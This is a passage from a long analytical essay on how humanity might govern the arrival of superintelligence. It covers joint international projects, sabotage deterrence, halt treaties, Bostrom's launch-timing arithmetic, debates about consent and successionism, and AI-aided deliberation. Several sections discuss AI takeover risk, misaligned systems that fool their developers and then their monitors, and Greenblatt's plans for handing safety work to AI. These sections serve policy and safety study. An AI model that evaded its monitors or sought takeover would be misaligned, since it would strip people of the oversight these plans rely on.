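Countries could also build advanced AI together, so that no member had to fear another member's victory. In the "Racing to the Precipice" model, merging teams usually makes a disaster less likely. People usually compare a joint project to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, instead compares it to Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded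 in 1964 to build a global satellite network. Hadshar and MacAskill prefer this comparison because they expect AGI to be mainly a commercial technology, as communications satellites were.

Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment. The United States began with 61 per cent, so it could block any important decision, but it needed partners with at least another 12.5 per cent to pass one. An AI project with similar rules would let the leading country keep most of the control it already has while giving its partners some influence. Intelsat also started under temporary rules that committed its members to negotiate permanent ones. The permanent rules took effect in 1973 and capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. A dominant country therefore did accept a smaller share later, though satellites offered it far less power than a superintelligence would.

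A joint project would reduce racing only if its members also banned rival projects at home. Members could check on each other by placing their own staff inside the project and tracking chips, and they could expel a member that cheated and cut off its access to chips and models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a team separate from the people managing the risks estimate the probability of catastrophe at every stage of development. It also proposes plans for what to do if the project discovers an unacceptable risk, someone steals a model, or insiders try to seize power. The project could end by becoming an ordinary company, as Intelsat did in 2001, or by handing its models to the member governments, but either would again raise the question of who controls the models.

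Intelsat is weakest as a precedent for managing rivalry between major powers, where the danger is greatest. The Soviet Union did not join the Western-designed organisation in the 1960s, and it helped found a rival network in 1971. An AI project run by the United States and its allies would similarly leave the race with China in place, and might intensify it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concluded that merging the Western projects would probably be a mistake, largely because it would concentrate power.

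### One state held back by its rivals

The remaining design needs no agreement between rivals. One country would build superintelligence and use its lead to control what others did. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), advised Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The president and a few officials would decide how it proceeded. They could ban private competitors at home, but could stop foreign projects only through export controls, threats or force. Intelligence agencies would check on other countries without their permission. The Institute for Progress has recommended that American agencies develop ways to do this, but as part of a broader policy rather than for a race.

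Such a project might begin even if nobody planned it as stewardship. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a government that feared AI companies would leave superintelligence in private hands, and argued that nationalising the companies would be the simplest promise for a presidential candidate to make.

Rivals are unlikely to wait quietly for the project to succeed. Some strategists propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. Any country that seemed about to gain control of the world through AI could expect others to sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and later perhaps with strikes on its data centres, so none would try. Supporters want countries to state clearly how they would escalate, to build data centres far from cities, and to let rivals see enough of their work to avoid needless attacks. The arrangement would last until a country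 escaped the threat of sabotage or the countries negotiated something better.

The two halves of this design, a secure national project and deterrence by sabotage, conflict. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American laboratories are open to espionage and sabotage, and treats closing those gaps as essential for a national project. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, research for the report turned up one attack on a data centre that would have shut it down for months if it had succeeded. But deterrence by sabotage works only while data centres stay vulnerable. A national project that became secure would no longer be deterred, so its rivals would have reason to strike while it was still vulnerable.

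They would also need to know when to strike. A critic of Plan A points out in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that radar can detect a nuclear attack, but an approaching intelligence explosion might show up only as a disagreement among experts. A government might wait too long for certainty, or act on suspicion and start a war over a harmless training run.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* identifies a further problem with Plan A's threat to destroy computing. Nuclear deterrence stops the United States from attacking Russia because Russia would attack in return. Similarly, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres because it would lose its own. If the United States broke the deal, China could punish it and suffer an enormous and certain loss, or it could join the race. Suppose that China would count the loss of its data centres as 10 and permanent defeat as 100.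 Punishment is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of defeat by more than ten percentage points. An attack might lower that chance by much less, because the Americans could copy their models and algorithms to safety beforehand.

But a threat can deter even if it might not be carried out. Suppose breaking the deal would leave the United States 20 better off if China did not retaliate and 100 worse off if it did. The United States should then keep the deal if it thinks the chance of retaliation is more than one in six. Leaders have carried out threats that harmed their own side before, and neither government could be sure that the other would weigh the consequences calmly. The threat is therefore useful against a cautious government, but a poor last defence against one that believes it is about to win.

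### Cheaper algorithms, withdrawal and permanent power

Limits on computing become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years. Sixteen H100s could train it in about a week, in a run too small for anyone to monitor. A single breakthrough could have a similar effect with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have been worth about two years of progress.

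This is why the halt agreement restricts research, which Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea". They see no alternative, because without a research ban governments might eventually have to monitor home computers. Plan A would let research continue but make it public, so that everyone could see a dangerous method and object to it. The subtitle of *Total research transparency would be nice* expresses the hope that people could learn what is frightening and stop doing it. But any secret project could also learn what works from the published research. A research ban, if it holds, therefore protects a limit on computing better, while open research makes it easier to know what the limit should be.

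Cheap computers are not yet a serious way around the limits. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run across scattered computers reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used specialised chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. This gap leaves a good deal of time, but a threefold improvement every year would eventually close it.

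A country might also withdraw openly. Under the halt agreement the chips would still exist, so the country could restart quickly. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories. Rebuilding might then take a decade or more, which would give others time to intervene. They decided against this because letting people keep using existing AI would make the agreement easier to accept, and they judged that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.

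Withdrawal from Plan A could be worse, because the number of chips would keep growing and open research would have spread the best methods. If the deal failed in 2035, dozens of companies might be able to race where only a few could before. One variant would focus mainly on limiting the number of chips and less on controlling algorithms. This would be easier to enforce, according to *Additional research for Plan A*, but it would give up some of the wealth meant to keep countries in the deal.

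Others worry that the authority would never end. Scher and colleagues admit that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near. If it is still many decades away, the surveillance would certainly do harm long before the danger arrived. Somebody would also have to decide that researchers had met the proposal's conditions for ending the halt, and by then the two governments on the council might like the arrangement. An agreement that expired unless its members renewed it would solve this problem, but it would give any one of them a regular chance to restart the race.

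The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds Plan A's surveillance alarming because people would use AI for almost everything, and auditors would have physical access to almost everything that passed through it. The plan would allow computing equal to only 100,000 H100s to handle private conversations with a firm promise to keep no records, while computing without that promise could reach the equivalent of 100 billion. A member of the Plan A team replied that other paths would leave fewer companies and countries with frontier AI, and that the public would see less of what they did. He also said the plan would still work with much more private use. That is a real concession, but nothing in the deal would force either government to honour it. The reply that ordinary people's computers would be left alone doesn't address the critic's concern, which is about the data centres.

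### Whether any of these designs would be a steward

A steward must understand the danger, and the halt agreement requires the least understanding. Its members need only agree that nobody knows where the danger begins and stop well short of it. Plan A's regulators would have to judge each year how far they could safely raise the ceiling. Open research and expert AIs would help them, but companies and voters who were getting rich would want it higher. A national project would employ experts, but its secrecy would keep outside researchers from finding its mistakes.

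Two equal governments might never reach a decision that a president in charge of a national project could make quickly. This is the main complaint in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* In one episode of the Plan A story, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China gives way. The critic objects that an agreement is supposed to replace this kind of contest with a procedure, and doubts that either country would make its economy so easy to wreck without such a procedure. He also doubts that any procedure would be acceptable to both countries, since a vote by other countries might go against either of them.

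The Plan A team member answered that he would welcome a better procedure, but that well-informed bargaining was still a great improvement on the present. He may be right, but much depends on what happens during the bargaining. Under the halt agreement, a new technique stays off the approved list until the technical body accepts it for use in larger runs, so a deadlock leaves the restriction in place. Plan A's ceiling also stays in place until both sides raise it. However, a new method below the ceiling might remain legal until both sides agreed to ban it, and the dangerous discovery in the story was such a method.

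The designs that include both the United States and China have the best chance of binding everyone, because those countries and their partners control nearly all the supply of advanced chips. But China has to want the deal. The critic thinks the American lead of about eight months might not last or might not frighten Beijing, and notes that China is ahead in many other areas, including batteries and industrial robots. The Plan A team member accepted that a weaker American position would give China less reason to sign, but thought it would give America more, since the country that is falling behind gains more from an agreement that keeps the two level. A deal may therefore be possible only while at least one side expects to lose and the other is not sure of winning.

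Under the halt agreement and Plan A, trust would have to come mainly from rivalry, since each government could inspect the other and refuse to cooperate with it. That protects Americans from China and Chinese people from the United States. It does much less to protect either country's citizens from their own government, or the rest of the world if the two governments decide to share control rather than give it up.

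## The third path: accept the danger and go on

People who expect AI development to continue without a steward disagree about what they are accepting. Some expect a catastrophe they can't prevent, and ask how to behave in the meantime. Some think the benefits justify the risk. Others wouldn't count it as a loss if AI replaced humanity. People who think catastrophe is unlikely, perhaps because they consider AI an ordinary technology, don't belong to any of these groups, because they see little danger to accept.

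### Death with dignity

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people should help it to "die with dignity". The argument was serious, though the date let readers treat it as a joke. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. Doubling the odds adds one unit, whether they rise from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 or from 1:1 to 2:1. Ten doublings would turn odds of 1:1,000 into roughly even odds, so many efforts that each look hopeless could together give humanity a real chance.

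Yudkowsky was therefore warning people against desperate plans, not telling them to stop. He was especially wary of plans that work only if some convenient assumption is true. People who reason this way rarely stop at one assumption. If a plan needs three, each with a one in five chance of being true, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of applying to the real world. He also thought it foolish to lie or do anything monstrous for a plan that would almost certainly fail.

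*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the goal of raising the odds but calls the phrase "die with dignity" depressing and demotivating. In card games, an out is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one, and a player who needs an ace to win should play as if it will come. This is sound advice if the player makes the assumption once and remembers how unlikely it is, but Yudkowsky complained that people keep making such assumptions and forget how unlikely they are.

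Yudkowsky's later conduct fits his measure better than it fits resignation. By 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected to put policy and communications ahead of research, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book calling for a global ban on advanced AI. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain can still campaign for a halt if doing so doubles a small chance of survival. Death with dignity is advice for people who can't stop the development of AI, and it doesn't give anyone a reason to continue that development.

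### Bostrom's case for the gamble

The best argument for going on deliberately is in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom once compared humanity to children playing with a bomb, and he now compares it to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without one the patient will eventually die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them, including old age. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and he doesn't claim that this is the whole of ethics.

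He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching with a risk x of killing everyone gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever the risk is below 97 per cent. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent.

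Few people propose never building superintelligence, so it is more useful to compare launching it now with launching it later. Suppose that 0.75 per cent of people die each year, which is close to the present rate, and that success would save everyone alive at the time. With an 80 per cent chance of success, launching now would save 80 per cent of people on average. A year later, only 99.25 per cent of today's population would still be alive, so the delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success above about 80.6 per cent (80/0.9925), a gain of about 0.6 percentage points.

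When the risk is 20 per cent, a year of safety research has to remove only about 3 per cent of it to justify the wait. When the risk is 1 per cent, the research has to remove three quarters of it. Bostrom's own model assumes that safety research cuts the risk by the same proportion every year, and counts years of life instead of lives. His formula gives these waits:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 80% |
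|---|---|---|
| **5%** | None | 18 years |
| **10%** | 8 months | 14 years |
| **50%** | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| **90%** | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. A long wait is unnecessary if research reduces the risk quickly, and waiting can be pointless if progress is very slow.

However, the model overstates the harm of short delays. To produce an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die every year. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, but his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. The higher rate is a reasonable average over several decades, as the people now alive grow old, but it is more than three times too high for next year. This can change whether waiting is better. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a twentieth each year, the first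 year of delay adds one percentage point to the chance of success. At Bostrom's assumed death rate, the delay would have to add about two points to be worthwhile, so launching at once is better. At the real death rate, 0.6 points is enough, so waiting is better.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. In the version of his model that assumes this, the best plan is often "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months, or a few years, before deploying it fully.

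### When more than present lives counts

Whether delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the benefit. Suppose success would add only 20 years to each life. A year's delay deprives the 0.75 per cent who die during it of an 80 per cent chance of those 20 years, an average loss of 0.12 years per person. But everyone else lives another year before taking the risk, and in the 20 per cent of cases where the launch fails, that year is a gain, worth 0.2 years on average. The delay is then worthwhile even if safety doesn't improve. With 1,400 years at stake, the extra year hardly matters, and the safety improvement needed falls only from 0.6 percentage points to about 0.5.

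People also differ widely from the average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying this year, and should accept a year's delay if it adds 0.06 percentage points to the chance of success. Someone with a one in five chance of dying this year should accept it only if it makes success certain. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would mean launching sooner.

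Counting future generations nearly reverses the argument. Bostrom once estimated, conservatively, that 10^16 people might yet live on Earth. In the simple case, a year's delay loses about 48 million lives on average, since 60 million people die and 80 per cent of them would have been saved. If extinction would prevent 10^16 lives, the delay is worthwhile when it raises humanity's chance of survival by five in a billion. Deaths from old age then hardly affect the decision, but other threats to humanity do. If each year of waiting brought a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction from some other cause, the delay would have to add 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile.

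Some risk may be worth taking even on this wider view. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, from 2021, found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who valued their own survival would accept more risk. In the model, they might therefore respond to better safety techniques by launching sooner, which would leave the overall risk no lower.

Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind the gradual disempowerment argument, objected in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom had left out what living people want. He pointed out that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that in Bostrom's version of the surgery a social planner decides when to operate on the patient. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He defended the narrow view as one component of a more plausible ethics,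 and said philosophers are right to study such components separately. That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but nobody can take a launch date from it without first deciding how much the omitted considerations matter.

Other participants complained that the model treats death as the worst outcome. They pointed out that a few people might align superintelligence to themselves and keep everyone else in servitude for centuries, and a longer life would then make things worse. Another participant asked why anti-ageing medicine was only a side case. Bostrom accepted that progress there would justify waiting longer, but noted that it had been slow so far. If ordinary medicine cut the death rate to a tenth of its present level, the improvement needed in the simple case would fall from 0.6 points to 0.06.

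### Risking everyone's life without asking

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi that reaches a drawbridge just as the bridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks AI companies are behaving worse than the driver, because they risk far more lives, nobody knows the odds, and they have not asked the people they put at risk.

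Häggström doesn't demand zero risk, since even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off events that end in a world war. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person name a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development, and gave his own as 2 per cent. Häggström declines to name his, but puts it far below the present risk, which he judges to be above 10 per cent. He also warns against applying such a figure to each product separately. If every new model had a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

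Consent is harder to define for a whole species than for a patient. Nobody could build a railway if every person had a veto, but without vetoes some people bear a risk they refused. Häggström therefore gives up on informed consent in the medical sense and asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population. He found it shocking that Bostrom's paper did not mention consent.

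A defender of the gamble can add to the story that one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge. Jumping is then less absurd, since refusing may also lead to a death. But the driver should still ask the other passengers, and the sick passenger's need doesn't determine how much risk the others must take.

The defender can add that nobody has asked the 60 million people who would die during a year's delay whether they agree to wait. This reply is better because it shows that delay also imposes a loss on people who may not have agreed to it. But unlike a fatal launch, a year's delay leaves survivors who can still decide to launch. Most people also think killing someone is worse than failing to rescue them, a difference that isn't included in Bostrom's arithmetic.

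Under the majority rule, 60 per cent of people could vote to launch and stake the lives of the other 40 per cent, and of children too young to vote. Häggström's standard gives a government authority to act without each person's permission, as a vote for war does. A defender of the gamble could accept that standard and try to win the vote.

How people would vote is uncertain. Häggström expects most people to think that a thousand-year life at a serious risk of extinction is a mad offer. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The patients clearly wanted to go on living, but they weren't asked whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so. No institution could hold the worldwide vote that Häggström wants, so even a gamble with consent would need some of the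 political machinery that the second path involves building.

### Welcoming a successor

Successionism is the view that replacement by AI need not be a loss. Its best-known defender is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that AI or AI-enhanced people will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now.

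The first step in Sutton's argument is the complaint that there are no adults in the room, which he treats as a premise rather than a problem to solve. The premise is too weak for his argument, because a lack of general agreement doesn't rule out agreement on one danger. Countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without agreeing about how to run the world. The last step is also doubtful as it stands, since the cleverest people rarely govern the rest, although the gap between people and a superintelligence would be much wider.

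Succession could be terrible even if it is inevitable, and Sutton accepts that some versions would be bad. He welcomes it for other reasons. He sees the universe as passing from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and now to beings that other beings design. He thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as strangers or as offspring to be proud of. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he also argued against centralised control based on fear and in favour of decentralised cooperation. Sutton says the change calls for "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* also reports his claim that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

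Patel answered that kinship isn't enough. The Nazis were human, and people would be right to worry if they learned that the next generation would be Nazis. Parents don't plan their children's careers, but they do try to raise them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether everyone shares any values, and suggested that change should at least be voluntary. That concession brings him close to Häggström, because a succession that most people opposed would not be voluntary. The successors might also have no experiences, or care about nothing of value, and then even someone with no loyalty to the human species would have lost something. So successionists also have a reason to want someone to check what the successors are like before they take over.

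### Whether anyone has chosen to go on

Bostrom writes most of his paper as if somebody could set the launch date, though he notes that nobody has full control over it. Development now continues mainly through separate decisions by developers about their next model, by investors about data centres, and by governments about what to leave unregulated. Nobody has chosen the total risk that these decisions add up to.

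One test of whether a developer has accepted the danger is whether it would go on even if it could stop every rival at once. A developer that would stop in that case is going on against its own judgement because of the race. Häggström thinks company leaders who have spoken openly about extinction go on for several reasons, including the belief that somebody else would build the technology anyway, distrust of their rivals, confidence that they can solve alignment in time, and commercial pressure. He insists that these reasons explain their behaviour but do not excuse it.

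A deliberate gambler would also behave differently from developers in a race. Bostrom's gambler keeps comparing each year's deaths with that year's progress in safety, and holds back if tests go badly. Racing developers follow no such rule, and they may have no time for the pause before deployment that Bostrom considers most valuable. He would prefer the leading developer to use up its lead on that pause, because this needs no new authority and the pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates present leads at a few months. Any longer pause would need an agreement between rivals or an order from governments, so the more careful form of the gamble still depends partly on a steward.

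Bostrom also describes how delay could continue by default. Suppose an international body could set the date, and its members were always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. They and their successors could postpone the date each time it arrived, without anyone ever deciding to give up superintelligence. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but worries about it more where a single body controls the timing.

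## Doing both: imperfect alignment, imperfect institutions and AI that helps to govern

The choice between aligned AI, governing institutions and accepting the danger is stark only if each path either succeeds completely or fails. Many people who work on AI risk think a path can partly succeed, and that this makes the others easier. A treaty that delays superintelligence by three years achieves little if alignment takes another thirty, but it may be enough if researchers already have methods that nearly work. An AI that nobody would trust to run the world could still help treaty inspectors search satellite photographs.

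Weak measures can also add up to a fairly strong one. If one advanced system in ten has dangerous goals despite its developers' efforts, and monitoring catches four in five of those before they do harm, only 2 per cent of all systems get past both measures. But a system that has fooled its developers may be unusually good at fooling its monitors too. If monitoring catches only one in five, 8 per cent get past both, and monitoring has added little.

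### Whether there are only three courses

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive AI. In two of them, AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, either because the science proves too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). In the other two, AI becomes extremely powerful but doesn't destroy humanity. Under alignment, its goals keep it from doing so. Under oversight, some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

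A cultural plateau is the strictest form of the political path, and alignment is the aim of the technical one. Oversight needs both, since engineers must invent the tools and somebody must make every developer use them. Anyone who goes on without a steward still depends on one of the four survival stories coming true, and only the technical plateau requires almost nothing of anyone.

The three philosophers doubt that progress will stall, because a great deal of money and talent is going into AI and AI could help to improve itself. Even systems of roughly human ability, they add, might threaten humanity. They also set a demanding test, which is whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years. A stall of forty years would not be long enough to pass, though it would greatly help anyone trying to solve alignment or negotiate a treaty. Nobody can decide to have a stall, so it isn't a fourth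 course of action. The possibility of a stall is mainly a reason to avoid costly measures that would be hard to undo.

Leonard Dung, another philosopher, thinks the list leaves out a world of many superhuman AI systems, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He suggests that, similarly, no human has yet caused an existential catastrophe because one person lacks the power and large groups who wanted to would find it hard to organise.

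In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth story, and their simplest model favours it. Suppose each superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 30 per cent chance of survival. If there are thousands and they bargain peacefully, about 30 per cent will be aligned, and humanity will keep roughly that share of the world's resources. Most people would much prefer this to a 30 per cent chance of having everything. The advantage could disappear if the systems fought, if the misaligned ones could easily kill everyone, or if the aligned ones were less capable and so had less bargaining power. The model also assumes that the systems differ. If every developer used the same alignment method, nearly all of them might be aligned or nearly none, and having thousands would offer no protection.

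The list of survival stories also gives a way to estimate the risk that AI will destroy humanity. If each of the original four had a 50 per cent chance of coming true once the earlier ones had failed, the risk would be 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the risk would be 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent. Dung points out that this estimate is too high if a survival story has been left out, whereas adding up the ways AI could destroy humanity gives an estimate that is too low if one of those is missing. He recommends using both methods. Cappelen and his co-authors agree in principle, but doubt that they have missed much.

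Another proposal is to make people more capable first, through biotechnology, closer links between brains and computers, or eventually minds copied into machines. Its supporters like that the change would be gradual, so people could keep settling their differences along the way. But biological enhancement is slow. An exceptionally gifted child born through genetic selection in 2027 would not turn 25 until 2052. This kind of enhancement therefore needs a halt lasting decades, so it can't replace one. More intelligent people might also be no more trustworthy, and some would be better at building dangerous AI.

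People can't fully pursue all the survival stories at once, because they require different behaviour. Those who hope for a ban should be ready to use an AI accident to win support for it, while those who rely on oversight try to prevent accidents. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne stress that they don't support causing accidents. They also warn that AI systems might be more likely to turn dangerous if people constantly destroyed and replaced them, took the products of their work and frustrated their goals. Some forms of strict control could therefore make alignment harder.

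### Greenblatt's five plans

How much safety work people can do depends on how much delay those in power will accept. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a plan for each of several levels of political will, plus a Plan E for a world with almost none. Most of the plans end with people handing off safety work to AI systems.

| Plan | Who provides the political will | Lead time for safety | What happens |
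|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Many countries, cooperating closely | 10 years | Heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly under control |
| **B** | The American government | 1 to 3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| **C** | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a fast and possibly "janky" handoff |
| **D** | A small team inside a company | Very little | The team uses limited computing power to get research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
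| **E** | Almost nobody | Almost none | People concentrate on creating political will |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. The overall risk is the sum of the risks under each plan, each multiplied by the chance that the world ends up with that plan. If, purely for illustration, the risk rises in equal steps from A to E (7, 24, 41, 58 and 75 per cent) and all five plans are equally likely, the overall risk is the average, 41 per cent.

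The calculation also shows where effort helps most. Suppose instead that Plan A has a 5 per cent chance of happening and Plan D a 40 per cent chance. Halving the risk under Plan A would lower the overall risk by less than 0.2 percentage points, while cutting the risk under Plan D by a tenth would lower it by 2.3 points. Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

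Changing which plan the world gets could be worth even more. With his two figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.68 points, so moving four points would lower it more than the improvement to Plan D would. That probably overstates what a political campaign could achieve by itself, because a world able to agree on Plan A would also tend to have more competent governments and more cautious companies. The agreement also might not last ten years. The AI Futures Project gave its own ten-year deal, a different proposal that is also called Plan A, only about an even chance of holding. If such a deal collapsed after four years, the world could end up with Plan C or D, and the safety work done in those four years might be the most valuable thing left.

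### Forecasts, bargains and inspections

If political will matters this much, AI might reduce the danger by making institutions better at recognising threats and reaching agreements. *AI tools for existential security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, recommends developing tools for this before AI gains the abilities that create the corresponding risks. The tools would improve forecasting and collective decisions, automate negotiation, and help verify compliance with treaties. The paper proposes these tools and does not report tests of them, but it is fairly easy to see how each might work.

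A government could ask an AI forecaster how likely a rival is to keep an agreement. It could first test the forecaster on events with outcomes that will soon be known. If the system gives each of a hundred events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 should happen. In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer should pause only if it thinks the chance of its rival pausing is above two thirds, so a forecast reliable enough to raise its estimate from 60 to 70 per cent would change its decision. A good record on elections and trade figures is weaker evidence that a system can predict whether people will keep control of a superintelligence, because nobody can check that prediction until it is too late.

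Automated negotiators could search for trades that diplomats miss. Suppose two countries must settle how often inspectors visit and who pays for them. Out of 10 points, one country gives the first issue 8 and the second 2, and the other country has the opposite priorities. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 5 points, but if each gives way on the issue it cares less about, each gets 8. People can find this bargain easily, but they might miss similar ones in a treaty with two hundred clauses and thirty signatories. Each country would still have to tell a negotiating system what it wanted, and might lie to get a better deal.

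AI could also decide where inspectors should look. Suppose ten of 10,000 industrial sites contain hidden AI chips. A system that flagged nine of the ten and 1 per cent of the rest would send inspectors to about 109 sites. If it flagged 10 per cent of the rest, they would have to visit about 1,000. An AI auditor might also read a data centre's confidential records, report only whether they showed banned training, and keep nothing else. That could ease one of the main difficulties with verification, but both sides would have to be sure the auditor was loyal to neither, which is an alignment problem on a smaller scale.

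These tools would help whoever had them. A better negotiator could help a few officials organise a coup, and a system that made promises unbreakable could make threats unbreakable as well. Better communication also isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where the two sides need inspectors and penalties more than a mediator.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers have tested AI most directly as a mediator in group discussion. Public deliberation can work very well and still be far too slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients, doctors and others revised the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. The new rules weighed ten factors and won wide praise, but the process took 20 years.

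Tessler and other researchers at Google DeepMind had already built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and described it in *Science* in 2024. People in small groups each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted perhaps 32 possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and a ranked-choice count of these predictions selected the leading drafts. The participants ranked those drafts themselves, criticized the one that came first, and ranked a new set that took their criticisms into account. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the revised one. Each question took about 15 minutes.

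According to *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), the 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. People chose the AI's statement in 56 per cent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Speed may matter more than this modest lead, because the AI needed seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes. Disagreement fell in groups that used the AI, but not in groups that discussed the question without a mediator. The researchers found the same pattern in a sample chosen to represent the British population.

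Tessler and colleagues say the simulated election contributed most to the machine's success, more than the quality of the drafting. It is also the easiest part to inspect and adjust, since its designers can change how the votes are counted. They already have a reason to watch it, because the machine weighted majority and minority opinions properly in the first round but gave minorities too much weight after receiving the criticisms. A small change in such a system could quietly favour one side in thousands of discussions at once.

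Winning people's endorsement is also a limited measure of success. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a scholar named Volpe, who argues that searching for the statement most people will accept may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. A group split over whether to halt AI development might endorse a statement that AI should be safe and benefit everyone, yet be no closer to a decision. People may also not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a German survey of 1,850 people in which respondents were less willing to join a discussion if AI was to run it, though the survey did not test any AI's actual work.

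Other projects have used AI for different parts of deliberation. For *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, people in six middle-income countries discussed policy by video in groups of eight to ten, while an AI-assisted platform managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members and stepped in when anyone was rude. The participants still had to spend about ten hours over two days. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this demand on people's time as the remaining bottleneck, because AI has made the mediator faster but people must still read, write and come back. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them, which would save a great deal of time. But the British participants moved closer together after taking part themselves, and people who send a representative may come back to an agreement that nobody has persuaded them to accept.

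The participants in these groups lost nothing by agreeing and gained nothing by cheating afterwards, unlike two governments deciding whether to shut down their most valuable industry. The experiments show that AI can help people find wording they agree on, which is an early and fairly easy part of making a treaty.

### Useful before it is dangerous

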